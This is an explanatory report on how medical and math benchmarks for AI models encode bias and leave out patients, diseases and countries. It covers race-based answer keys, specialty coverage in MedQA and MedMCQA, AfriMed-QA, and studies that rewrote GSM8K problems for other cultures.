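Ancestry is only a rough guide to which gene variants a person has inherited. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a dangerous skin reaction in people with a variant called HLA-B\*15:02, which is more common in people of Han Chinese or Thai descent. Ancestry is therefore a good reason to order a genetic test before prescribing the drug. But if the test is negative, the official answer is wrong if it still rules out the drug because the patient is Chinese.

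A patient's travel history usually matters when diagnosing an infection. A fever after a month in Ghana suggests malaria, whatever the traveller's ethnicity. If an answer key gives malaria as the diagnosis for a Ghanaian man who has not left Toronto for ten years, that answer is based on his nationality instead of his travel history.

The race factor in kidney function equations is hard to justify because it used "Black" as a stand-in for unmeasured influences on creatinine. Doctors can reduce this problem by also measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does.

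### Broken questions and unfair ones

Many faulty questions have problems unrelated to race or country, such as missing images or text. For Medmarks, a practising physician reviewed samples from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA and MedMCQA. One MedQA question refers to a photograph of a woman's nails that the dataset doesn't include. Another asks how to treat a man with chest pain and depends on a missing heart tracing. A third asks about a study whose summary is missing. In MedMCQA, a dental question asks for the right blade angle and offers only "A", "B", "C" and "D" as answers. These are presumably labels on a missing diagram, although Pal and colleagues tried to remove questions with images.

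Some official answers were misleading. In one question from CareQA, which uses Spanish exams for specialist training, the treatment of choice for a diabetic patient with a large infected swelling near the anus is surgical drainage. The physician accepts this answer but points out that the patient also needs antibiotics. Another CareQA question asks which single antibiotic to start for severe pneumonia in intensive care. The physician calls the treatment inappropriate, citing an American guideline. The objection may well hold in Spain too, but reviewers who check one country's exam against another's guideline could mistake a national difference for an error.

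Warner and colleagues give examples from this review but no error rate. Other checks have also found ordinary mistakes:

- *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a key in another benchmark, MedExQA, that names the wrong nerve for chewing.
- In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a clinician agreed with the key on only 52.0% of 319 MedQA questions. The researchers had chosen questions that were hard for GPT-4, which probably favoured those with bad keys, so the figure says little about MedQA as a whole.
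- An automated audit in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged 26.6% of MedCalc-Bench's test answers as probably wrong. Common causes included misread patient notes and faulty scoring logic.

A biased answer key is right for some patients and wrong for others, so a reviewer can look for bias by changing the patient's group in the question and asking whether the correct answer should change. An ordinary error, such as a missing photograph, makes a question defective regardless of the patient's group. But ordinary errors can also become unfair if they are concentrated in one set of questions. For example, garbled text in MedMCQA could lower a model's score on Indian exam questions for reasons unrelated to its medical knowledge.

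There appears to be no published count of biased or outdated answer keys in MedQA or MedMCQA, so we don't know how common they are. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), raters rechecked MedQA's American questions for missing information, wrong answers and ambiguity. These categories don't distinguish keys that were always wrong from keys that have become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) defines a more suitable measure, the share of cases in which a model's up-to-date answer is marked wrong because the key is old, but applies it to general knowledge.

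Official answers based on race are probably rare in MedQA, since few explanations in the Step 2 practice bank recommended different care by race. Outdated answers are probably more common, especially in MedMCQA, which has exam questions going back to 1991.

To count them, an auditor would need to know which guideline each key followed and when. Epstein recorded this for every AusClinBench question, quoted the exact sentence that supported the key, and used software to check that the sentence was still on the source page. One key, on acute rheumatic fever, was still out of date. In Australia, the disease mostly affects Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Any model that gave the current answer was marked wrong until Epstein corrected the key and rescored the replies.

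## Which patients, diseases and countries do medical benchmarks leave out?

A disease missing from a benchmark is harder to notice than an outdated answer, because a model that would get questions about the disease wrong loses no marks. Someone can recheck a question and correct an outdated answer, as Epstein did for acute rheumatic fever. Leaving out diseases is a domain bias, and also a societal bias when those diseases mainly affect one age group or region.

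### How coverage can change a ranking

Suppose model A answers 95% of questions about adults correctly but only 70% of questions about children, while model B scores 92% and 88%. Each model's overall score is the average of its two scores, weighted by the share of questions about each group. If 6% of the questions concern children, model A's overall score is 0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 70% = 93.5%.

| Share of questions about children | Model A | Model B | Leader |
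|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 93.5 | 91.8 | A |
| 20% | 90.0 | 91.2 | B |

Model A leads by 3 points on adults and model B leads by 18 points on children. Their overall scores are equal when one question in seven (14.3%) is about a child, because 3 × 6/7 = 18 × 1/7. A hospital where a quarter of the patients are children would be better off with model B, but a benchmark with fewer than one child case in seven would rank model A higher.

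Real models show similar reversals. *InclusionMed* (2026) compared 22 models on five medical benchmarks. One of them, HealthBench Professional, uses criteria written by physicians to score replies in 525 conversations where clinicians ask for help. On this benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 beat Grok 4.7 in five of the six specialty groups, including internal medicine, where it scored 60.8 to Grok's 56.3. In psychiatry, however, Grok scored 62.1 and Fable 45.4. If a test covered just these two specialties, Grok would lead when more than about 21% of the questions were on psychiatry. The exact threshold is uncertain because the psychiatry scores are based on at most 64 cases.

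The same thing may happen with exam questions, but the evidence is weaker. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 145 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA in each of six specialties. The reasoning model s1.1-32B beat DeepSeek-R1-70B in four specialties and lost to it in neurology and paediatrics. No gap was larger than 2 percentage points, which is well within chance for 145 questions.

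### A count of 18,707 health questions

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, a study by researchers at Apple, tallies the contents of six public benchmarks for health AI. Two contain short questions like those people type into a search engine, one contains posts to an online medical forum, and one contains simulated conversations with a chatbot. The other two contain synthetic cases built around data from fitness trackers. None of the six comes from an exam. The researchers removed 1,327 questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707.

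GPT-5.2 labelled the questions by features such as the patient's age, the disease and what the user wanted to know, except for the fitness-tracker cases, which were labelled by fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.5 separately labelled the chatbot conversations and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 90% of the labels. Two physicians reviewed 80 questions and judged about 97% of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable. They checked only risk, purpose and topic, so their review doesn't directly support the figures for age, but the two models agreed on the patient's age group 98.6% of the time.

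| Patient group or disease | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,190 | 6.4% |
| Adults over 65 | 861 | 4.6% |
| COVID-19 | 365 | 2.0% |
| Diabetes | 244 | 1.3% |
| Malaria | 39 | 0.21% |
| Tuberculosis | 25 | 0.13% |

The age figures are easy to misread because the Apple paper describes the remaining 89% of questions as being about a "standard adult", while its detailed table calls this group "age unspecified". The typical search question is seven or eight words long and rarely gives an age. "What causes swollen ankles?" would count as a question about a standard adult even if an 80-year-old asked it.

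But the 4.6% figure overstates how many older patients the benchmarks describe. Fitness-tracker cases account for 659 of the 861 questions about older adults, and each case appears three or five times with a different question each time, so those 659 questions describe only 189 people. Without the fitness-tracker data, the share of questions about older adults falls to 1.3%.

The Apple team also compared the purpose of the questions with the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office. Managing a long-term illness accounted for 5.5% of questions but 39% of visits, and prevention for 2.7% of questions but 23% of visits. New symptoms accounted for about 24% of both.

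The team argues that the benchmarks offer little evidence on whether models do worse on the neglected subjects. If a model answered 90% of the 25 tuberculosis questions correctly, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

### What exam questions cover

Before anyone writes an exam question, the exam board draws up a content plan that sets how much of the exam to give to each organ system, subject or stage of care. If the board allots 10% of a 200-question exam to the heart, the writers must supply 20 heart questions, however many heart patients the local clinics see. Practice websites have a strong reason to follow the same plan, because their customers want to rehearse the real exam. MedQA's American questions came from such websites, so the benchmark's mix of topics probably roughly matches the plan.

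*What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (Yan, Wu et al., 2025) introduces S-MedQA, a dataset of questions from MedQA and MedMCQA sorted by specialty. GPT-3.5 assigned each question to one of the 55 specialties that the European Union recognises, repeating this five times with different instructions. The team kept a label if at least three of the five answers agreed. A medical expert checked 1,000 questions and found 90.8% of the majority labels correct. The final dataset includes only the 15 specialties with more than 500 questions each, which cover about 70% of the original questions.

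| Specialty | Training questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 3,000 | 12.3% |
| Neurology | 2,954 | 12.1% |
| Endocrinology | 2,384 | 9.8% |
| Infectious diseases | 2,161 | 8.9% |
| Haematology | 2,005 | 8.2% |
| Gastroenterology | 1,934 | 7.9% |
| Emergency medicine | 1,597 | 6.6% |
| Paediatrics | 1,553 | 6.4% |
| Nephrology | 1,550 | 6.4% |
| Respiratory medicine | 1,253 | 5.1% |
| Rheumatology | 1,115 | 4.6% |
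| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 913 | 3.7% |
| Oncology | 770 | 3.2% |
| Psychiatry | 656 | 2.7% |
| Dermatology | 531 | 2.2% |

The shares here use the sum of the rows, which is 70 more than the total that Yan and colleagues give.

Geriatrics and tropical medicine were among the 55 possible labels, but neither reached 500 questions. The exams may still cover old age and malaria, because a question about an 80-year-old with heart failure would probably be labelled cardiology, and one about malaria would probably be labelled infectious diseases. Questions about children can also be labelled by disease. One of the examples that the team gave GPT-3.5 to learn from describes a six-year-old boy with what appears to be diphtheria, and its label is infectious diseases. A count by specialty will therefore miss many of the children and older people in a benchmark.

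The table also combines MedQA and MedMCQA, which have different content plans. S-MedQA's test set gives a rough idea of MedQA alone, because S-MedQA appears to use MedMCQA only for training questions. A medical expert labelled all 899 questions in the test set, including 90 as paediatrics. Those 90 are about 7% of MedQA's 1,273 American test questions, so a benchmark with MedQA's mix would rank model A first in the example above. Obstetrics and gynaecology made up 10% of the 899 questions, compared with 4% in the table. Either MedQA and MedMCQA differ a good deal on this subject or GPT-3.5 often gave such questions another label.

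MedMCQA follows the subjects of Indian medical education. Pal and colleagues report that it covers 21 subjects and 2,400 healthcare topics, but the questions are spread unevenly across subjects. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' breakdown of the test set, dentistry accounts for nearly a fifth of the questions, compared with 6.1% for general medicine, 4.0% for social and preventive medicine and 3.1% for paediatrics. An exam designed for doctors would not include so much dentistry, so these questions probably came from material for dentists. In that case, the mix of subjects reflects the choice of sources more than any plan for what to cover. The subject list in *Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Classification of Medical Subjects* (2024) includes forensic medicine and anaesthesia but has no category for the care of older people.

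*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks, including both exams and other kinds, and recorded which disease categories and hospital departments each one covered. It used the main chapters of the World Health Organization's disease classification and China's official list of departments. On average, a benchmark covered 21.8% of the categories.

Diseases of the muscles, bones and connective tissue appeared in the most benchmarks (16), followed by skin diseases (15), respiratory diseases (14) and cancers (13). Chen and colleagues suggest this is because there are many public scans and photographs of these conditions. Mental disorders appeared less often, which they attribute to the difficulty of standardising interviews and life histories. Among departments, surgery had the most benchmarks (12), while rehabilitation, occupational health and child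 health care had few.

This review is better evidence about specialised benchmarks than about exams, because only 14 of its 56 benchmarks test medical knowledge from sources such as exams and textbooks. It counts benchmarks rather than questions, so a small set of X-rays can count as much as all of MedMCQA. It reports no benchmark for conditions that begin around birth, although it includes MedQA, whose paediatric questions very likely include some about newborns. The review may have recorded only each benchmark's main topics.

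### Should a benchmark match real patients?

A licensing exam would be worse if its questions matched how often doctors see each disease. Bacterial meningitis is rare, but a patient can die within hours if the doctor misses it, so it should get more questions than its share of appointments. Colds are very common, but ten questions about them would reveal little more than one.

This is a good defence of the exam, but not always of a benchmark made from it. The content plan is the right comparison for a claim that a model knows what a new doctor should know. A hospital choosing an assistant for its wards should compare the benchmark with its own mix of patients, giving extra weight to dangerous mistakes. For a claim about health worldwide, the benchmark should be compared with the illnesses people have worldwide.

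Whether a disease seems underrepresented can depend on the standard of comparison. Malaria and tuberculosis kill more than 1.8 million people a year, about 3% of deaths worldwide, but account for only 0.34% of the questions in the Apple study, so they are badly underrepresented relative to deaths. Malaria alone accounts for 0.21% of the questions, which is far too much relative to American doctors' visits, because the United States has only about 2,000 malaria cases a year and hundreds of millions of visits. The Apple study uses American visits to judge the coverage of long-term illness and worldwide deaths to judge the coverage of malaria, so its findings don't all describe a shortfall against the same standard.

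Visits are also an imperfect guide to what people ask a chatbot. Someone with well-controlled high blood pressure may see a doctor four times a year for routine checks and have no questions in between.

An evaluator can publish a separate score for each specialty or age group instead of choosing a single mix of questions. Users can then weight the scores to match their own patients. This only works if each group has enough questions. With 90 paediatric questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is too wide to separate most leading models. Weighting also can't correct for diseases that the benchmark leaves out entirely.

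The gaps also matter less if skill in one area of medicine carries over to others, because a high overall score is then good evidence about the missing areas too. Yan and colleagues found some support for this when they trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one specialty each. Training on neurology raised the model's cardiology score from 64.0% to 69.9%, slightly more than training on cardiology did (69.3%). They suggest that the training mostly helped the model with medical questions in general. But the experiment measured gains from a little extra training, so it can't show that the model already knows every specialty equally well.

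Good performance in one area of medicine may not carry over to others. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), models did well in gastroenterology and emergency medicine but poorly in dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy. Their scores in general internal medicine were also a poor guide to their scores in narrow fields such as pathology. *LiveMedBench* suggests that this is because common conditions have more training data, which is plausible, but it did not test this.

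Models do not always score poorly in specialties with few exam questions. Psychiatry and obstetrics and gynaecology both have small shares in S-MedQA, but among the ten leading models in *InclusionMed*, the median score on HealthBench Professional was lowest in psychiatry (49.4) and highest in obstetrics and gynaecology (60.6).

A very low score in a neglected field can also come from errors in the benchmark's answer key. All ten models that Testoni and Calixto tested scored between 27% and 35% on MedExQA's speech and language pathology questions, where guessing would give 25%. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, scored above 80% in every other specialty. It would be strange for strong models to know almost nothing about one field, so a faulty answer key is a likely explanation. MedExQA is also the benchmark with the wrong answer about the nerve for chewing.

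### Mostly American settings

*InclusionMed* also recorded the country in which each task takes place. Of the 338 tasks with an identifiable country, 318 (94%) were tied to the United States. The other 696 of the 1,034 tasks in its five benchmarks gave no clear sign of a country, so the true American share could be anywhere from 31% to 98%. One of the five benchmarks consists entirely of American administrative work, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment, which pushes the figure up.

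None of the five benchmarks is a licensing exam, so the 94% figure does not cover MedQA, although MedQA's US portion is likely to be at least as American. The team considered NEJMQA-Exams, a benchmark of exam questions, but dropped it because the best models all scored at least 85%.

The wider field is less lopsided, at least in where benchmarks come from. Of the 388 candidate benchmarks the team collected, 37% listed a first institution in the United States and 32% listed one in China, but 88% included English.

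A benchmark can cover more specialties without covering more countries. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MedXpertQA* that older exam benchmarks lack depth in fields such as family medicine and addiction medicine. To fill these gaps, they collected questions from 17 American specialty board exams as well as the licensing exams. They acknowledge that the benchmark mainly reflects American practice.

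Translation doesn't solve the problem either, because a MedQA question in Swahili still describes an American patient in an American hospital, but it can test how well models handle other languages. *HealMed* (2026) translated 1,000 examples from nine existing datasets, including MedQA, into eight languages, and two medical experts reviewed every translation. Across 14 models, average accuracy on the multiple-choice and logic questions was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The gap was much smaller for the five proprietary models, whose accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu together was only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their accuracy in the six languages with more digital text.

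### AfriMed-QA and other locally written questions

A better check on American content is to have people elsewhere write the questions. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) did this for Africa. The team included researchers from Kenyatta University in Kenya, the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, Google Research and Masakhane, an African network of language-technology researchers. According to *KGARevion* (2024), a paper on a medical question-answering system tested on the dataset, AfriMed-QA has 15,275 questions from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries. The contributors included people with and without clinical training. The questions cover 32 specialties and include both multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

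In the first published results, models did worse on AfriMed-QA's multiple-choice questions than on MedQA. This could be because models know less about African medicine, because AfriMed-QA's questions are harder, or because more of its answer keys are wrong.

Models may also have seen MedQA's questions during training, which would raise their MedQA scores without any difference in medical knowledge. *KGARevion* argues that this could not have happened with AfriMed-QA, because the questions came from health systems whose data are not online and because its own model was older than the dataset. The argument is reasonable for that model, although a contributor could have borrowed a question from a textbook. It does not hold for newer models, because AfriMed-QA has been public since 2024.

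Separating these explanations requires knowing which questions depend on local circumstances. The correct dose of a common antibiotic may be the same in Accra and Boston, but the answer to a question about a child with fever may differ, because malaria is a likely cause in Accra and a very unlikely one in Boston. Annotators have marked the questions in MMLU that need cultural or regional knowledge, and similar labels would make AfriMed-QA much more informative. If a model did well on the general questions and badly on the local ones, the problem would probably be local medicine, whereas equally poor results on both would more likely come from difficult questions or faulty answer keys.

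Local authorship also has limits. Sixteen countries are fewer than a third of those in Africa, and contributors to an online dataset may not work where health care is scarcest. A score pooled across African countries could hide large differences between them, just as an American score can hide differences between specialties.

The most recent published scores on AfriMed-QA appear to be from August 2025, so they do not cover models released in 2026. In the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), ten models scored between 67.2% and 85.7% on the AfriMed-QA multiple-choice questions. The best MedQA scores on the Vals AI leaderboard are above 96%. This gap suggests that AfriMed-QA could still separate strong models when MedQA no longer can, but it does not measure how much harder the African questions are, because the leaderboard covers a different set of models.

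## Does the cultural setting of a word problem change the score?

The right treatment for a feverish child may differ between Accra and Boston, but arithmetic is the same in both. A mathematics problem can still be written as if the solver lives in the United States. In one GSM8K problem, the tooth fairy pays Sharon $5 for the first tooth, $1 each for the next three and half as much each for the last two. The total is $9, but a child from a country without the tooth fairy tradition first has to work out why someone is paying for teeth.

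Sometimes the solver must also infer a number from the setting. Another problem asks how many legs a pet shop's 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have, so the solver must know how many legs each kind of animal has. In a third, Tom gives his wife an anniversary trip with plane tickets at $5,000 each, and the solver must realise that two people are flying.

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, found words that would change from one country to another in 1,198 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set. Of those 1,198 problems, 87.1% contained a person's name, 31.8% a currency sign, 11.2% a food and 1.3% a sport. Translation alone does not remove the American setting. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) points out that mathematics tests in languages with little digital text rely heavily on translated problems, and looks at ways to adapt the names and currencies too.

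If models learned mostly from American text, an American setting could raise their scores for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Two teams tested this by rewriting GSM8K's problems with settings in other countries.

### Rewriting 1,198 problems for six countries

Karim and colleagues first marked the cultural words in 200 problems by hand. They turned seven of these problems into templates, replacing each cultural word with a placeholder such as "{Person name}" or "{food items}", and gave the seven to GPT-4o as examples. GPT-4o then made templates from the whole test set. Two of the researchers checked 130 of its templates and judged 73.8% and 79.2% of them free of mistakes, so the team corrected the full set over several rounds. The final set had 54 types of placeholder.

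For each country, the researchers collected local terms, such as names, foods and places, from Wikipedia, national websites and blogs. They chose Pakistan because they knew it well. They added Haiti, Moldova, Somalia, Suriname and the Solomon Islands because these are poorer countries that AI training data probably underrepresents. A program then filled in the placeholders, using the same replacement whenever a name recurred. The numbers stayed the same, and all six versions are in English apart from the replaced words.

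Fourteen models attempted every problem three times, and a problem counted as solved only if all three answers were right. This rule magnifies small differences in accuracy. A model with a 98% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would pass 94.1% of them. At 97% it would pass 91.3%, so a one-point drop in accuracy per attempt lowers the score by nearly three points.

Every model did worse on every version, 84 comparisons in all, and the average drop was 2.2 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.3% to 5.9%, but its detailed results include a drop of 6.3 points, for Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on the Solomon Islands version.

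### Is a drop of two points more than chance?

Both teams used McNemar's test, which compares two sets of results on matching problems. Suppose a model solves 60 problems only in the original version and 36 only in the rewritten one (the figures are invented). It solves 24 fewer of the 1,198 problems in the rewritten version, a drop of 2.0 percentage points.

McNemar's test ignores the problems that the model solved in both versions or in neither, because they don't affect the difference. If the setting made no difference, each of the other 96 problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

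(60 − 36)² / (60 + 36) = 576 / 96 = 6.0

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this drop would count as statistically significant. To correct for small samples, some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 5.5 here.

A larger drop can be weaker evidence. On the Haitian version, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 32 problems and gained 10, a drop of 1.8 points with a test statistic of 11.5. Phi-3 Medium had a larger drop of 2.3 points, but its test statistic is only 3.2 because many answers changed in both directions, with 137 problems lost and 109 gained.

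| Model | Score on the originals | Average drop (points) | Largest drop (points) | Significant drops, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 0.7 | 1.1 (Pakistan) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 2.3 | 2.9 (Pakistan) | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 1.3 | 2.0 (Pakistan) | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 3.2 | 4.6 (Somalia) | 6 |
| Mistral Saba | 87% | 0.8 | 1.3 (Moldova) | 0 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77% | 2.8 | 6.3 (Solomon Islands) | 1 |
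| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 4.5 | 5.9 (Somalia) | 6 |

Across all 14 models, 51 of the 84 drops were significant at the 5% level. If rewriting the problems had no effect, about four of the differences would be significant. The comparisons are not independent, since each model's six drops are measured from the same score on the original problems, but 51 is far too many to attribute to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores fell slightly in all six comparisons, but none of these drops was significant on its own.

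Mistral Saba's training data came partly from the Middle East and South Asia, and Karim and colleagues suggest that this familiarity helped it with the Pakistani problems. Its score dropped least on that version, by a net three problems, but it dropped by a net four on the Haitian version, so the evidence for familiarity is a difference of one problem.

### Which errors became more common

Karim and colleagues also used a language model to sort 18,887 wrong answers by type, and checked 50 of its labels by hand. Of the errors, 54.7% were faulty mathematical reasoning, 34.5% faulty calculation, 4.5% misunderstood relationships, and 4.0% mistakes with units or currency. But these figures include errors on the original GSM8K, so they mostly reflect how models fail at word problems in general. The increase in errors from the original to the rewritten problems is more informative about the effect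 of cultural setting.

| Type of error | Originals | Average rewritten version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 1,362 | 1,495 | 133 |
| Calculation | 890 | 938 | 48 |
| Relationships | 65 | 131 | 66 |
| Units or currency | 0 | 124 | 124 |
| Misread problem | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Other | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Errors involving relationships and currency make up 8.5% of all errors but 43% of the increase. This suggests that particular replacements caused much of the increase, rather than a general loss of reasoning ability in a foreign setting.

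The counts are rough, though. They show no unit or money mistakes by any of the 14 models on the original problems, which seems unlikely. The labelling model may have attributed errors to the currency more readily when the currency was unfamiliar. The total also includes 3,276 errors by Llama 3.1 70B, whose reported accuracy implies only about 1,000.

### The second adaptation

Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, rewrote the whole GSM8K test set for India, China, Korea, Japan and Africa. The African version draws on Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria. Again, the problems stayed in English and the numbers in them were unchanged.

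| | Karim and colleagues | Tomar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in each version | 1,198 | 1,319 |
| Source of the replacements | websites, searched by the researchers | GPT-4o-mini |
| Models | 14, open and closed | 6, all open |
| Scoring | right on all three attempts | a separate score for each of five prompts |

The largest average drop was 13 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on the African version. Nearly nine of those points come from one of the five prompts, which gave the model a worked example and told it to think step by step. With that prompt, it scored 77.0% on the originals and 33.2% on the African problems. With three of the other four prompts, it scored between 70.7% and 72.7% on the same African problems, so the 33.2% probably reflects answers in a form that the scoring software could not read, rather than difficulty with African names.

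The same fault appears to affect other scores. Gemma 2 9B scored 9.0% on the original American problems with the plainest prompt, but 75.2% when the prompt included a worked example. Gemma 3 27B appeared to do 1.3 points better on the Chinese version than on the originals, but that gain comes entirely from two prompts with which it scored about 85% on the originals, compared with 94% with another prompt.

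The comparison is cleaner for Qwen 2.5 72B. With the three prompts that gave it about 94% on the original problems, its score fell by between 1.7 and 4.0 points in every region. Karim and colleagues found similar drops for many of their models, so the two studies broadly agree once the most doubtful scores are excluded.

### Odd problems and damaged text

A drop in score after rewriting doesn't show that the change of culture caused it, because rewriting can also make a problem more confusing. In one original problem, Lisa and Peter sell 64 chocolate bars in boxes. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell boxes of Sai bhaji, a cooked dish of spinach and lentils, and the question is "How many Sai bhaji are in a box?" People don't normally count cooked spinach by the piece, so this version might puzzle a child in Karachi more than the original would.

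The Somali version of the pet shop problem is even stranger, because the program replaced "dogs", "cats" and "birds" with the Somali words *maroodi* (elephant), *shabeel* (leopard) and *gorgor* (a large bird of prey). Claude 3.5 Sonnet took *gorgor* to mean giraffe and counted 68 legs instead of 48. Its mistake was in Somali vocabulary, though the rest of the sentence was in English.

A replacement can also make the official answer doubtful. When Tom's wife was replaced with a brother-in-law or father-in-law, models counted one plane ticket instead of two. Karim and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar family structures, but one ticket is also a reasonable reading of the rewritten problem. An anniversary trip implies a couple, while a holiday given to a brother-in-law does not, although the problem still uses "they", which suggests more than one traveller.

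The program also sometimes damaged the text. One Moldovan problem reads "Aleksandr work was to mow the lawn, which took her 4 hours." Several published examples contain stray spaces, such as ". 75 gift bags" and "1 / 4". In the Haitian version of a problem about filling a pool, the price changes from "$.1" to "HTG .1", which GPT-4o read as 1 gourde. Karim and colleagues suggest that the model is not used to decimals in gourdes, but a decimal point after a space is also easy to miss.

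Small flaws in the text can lower even recent models' scores. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), GPT-5.2's score on GSM8K fell from 96.8% to 95.5% at the lowest rate of typing errors shown. A stray space may lower scores less than a misspelling, but a 1.3-point loss would be more than half the average drop in the six-country study.

In the second adaptation, language models chose the replacements, which risks introducing details that are wrong for the pupils' culture or country. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to adapt 60 GSM8K problems for pupils in India, Pakistan and Italy. In the Urdu and Sindhi versions, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-searching competition at Eid, which is not an Eid tradition. For Bengali-speaking pupils in India, the models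 used Bangladesh's currency in 77 of 101 cases.

Tomar and colleagues had three computer science students check every problem by hand. All three were of Indian origin, so they were better placed to catch such mistakes in the Indian version than in the Korean or African ones.

### Memorised originals, new names and rare words

GSM8K has been public since 2021, and its test problems are probably in the training data of many models. A model that has partly memorized a problem could do worse after any rewriting, even one that only moved the story from Boston to Chicago.

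In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 new versions of each, giving 50 tests of 100 problems. When they changed both the names and the numbers, 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original problems than on a typical new test. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the originals may have leaked into the training data.

They also tried changing only the names, including those of people, places, foods and currencies. Scores still varied from one test to another, but the score on the originals was now close to the middle of the range. New names did not make the problems much harder on average, which is some evidence against memorised wording as the main cause.

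However, this result can't rule out a drop of about two points, which is a difference of only two problems in a set of 100. Variation between tests also affects comparisons between countries. Karim and colleagues drew only one set of replacements for each country, so the difference between Haiti's average drop of 1.8 points and Somalia's of 2.5 may partly depend on which names and foods were assigned to which problems.

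*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) estimates more precisely how rewriting a problem affects scores when the country stays the same. It tested dozens of open models on 100 GSM8K problems and 20 new versions of each. In English, the new versions lowered scores by an average of 1.7 points (95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.6 to a drop of 4.0). That is most of the 2.2-point drop in the six-country study, though the models were different and the new versions changed the numbers as well as the names.

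Tokenization is another possible cause. Models read text in tokens, and an unfamiliar name may take several tokens where a common one takes one. When Karim and colleagues gave the three people in one problem Moldovan names, the problem grew from 104 tokens to 109. Longer input could disturb the model's reasoning, but there is little evidence of this here. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared how efficiently different models' tokenizers handled each of 15 languages and found no meaningful effect on scores. But they compared different models on the same text, so their result does not rule out an effect when unfamiliar names replace common ones within a single model.

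### A control that would separate the causes

Neither adaptation study included a version with new American settings. Such a version would show how much of the drop comes from rewriting alone. A further version with made-up names and foods would show the effect of unfamiliar words that belong to no culture. The results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Version of the same problems | Score |
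|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% |
| New American names, foods and places | 90.5% |
| Made-up names and foods | 90.2% |
| Pakistani names, foods and places | 90.0% |

Here the score on the Pakistani version is 2.0 points below the score on the original. Of that drop, 1.5 points come from rewriting the problems, which can stop a model from recalling the originals or introduce errors into the text. Unfamiliar words account for another 0.3 points, which leaves 0.2 for anything specific to Pakistan.

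The same program would have to produce all three rewritten versions so that any stray spaces affect them equally. Teachers in Pakistan would need to confirm that the local problems make sense and still have the same answers. Each version would also need several sets of names and repeated runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

A second check would take problems written in Pakistan and give them American settings. If models scored higher on the American versions, the reason could not be that they had memorized an American original.

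### What is known about current models

No one appears to have published a rerun of either adaptation on models released in 2026. The latest version of *Lost in Cultural Translation* dates from April 2026, but its models are from 2024 and early 2025. The drop was already too small to detect reliably in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a high score on the original problems did not guarantee a small drop. Mistral Large scored 92% on them and lost 3.2 points on average.

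The closest recent evidence comes from Enevoldsen and colleagues, who tested models including the Qwen3.5 series. They changed one cultural element by itself, replacing imperial units with metric ones in the English problems. Average scores moved by at most one point.

Native speakers also translated the problems into 14 other languages and adapted the currencies, units and cultural references. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 97.5% in English, 95.2% in Arabic, 93.8% in Ukrainian, 92.6% in German and 91.7% in French. Changing both the language and the setting therefore lowered its score by only 2.3 points in Arabic. Distance from American culture also does not easily explain the order, since the model scored lower in French and German than in Arabic.

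Another recent test shows that faulty questions can cause a large drop in scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with newly generated remarks on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores fell again, but GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 new remarks as truly irrelevant, and on those problems the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. GPT-4o was in both experiments, so better models can't explain the difference. The drop came from remarks that made the right answer unclear, much as the brother-in-law did in the problem about plane tickets.

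Rerunning the cultural adaptations on today's models could still detect an effect. At 96.8% accuracy, GPT-5.2 would miss about 42 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and a drop of two percentage points would mean about 26 more misses.

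## Which kinds of mathematics do the benchmarks leave out?

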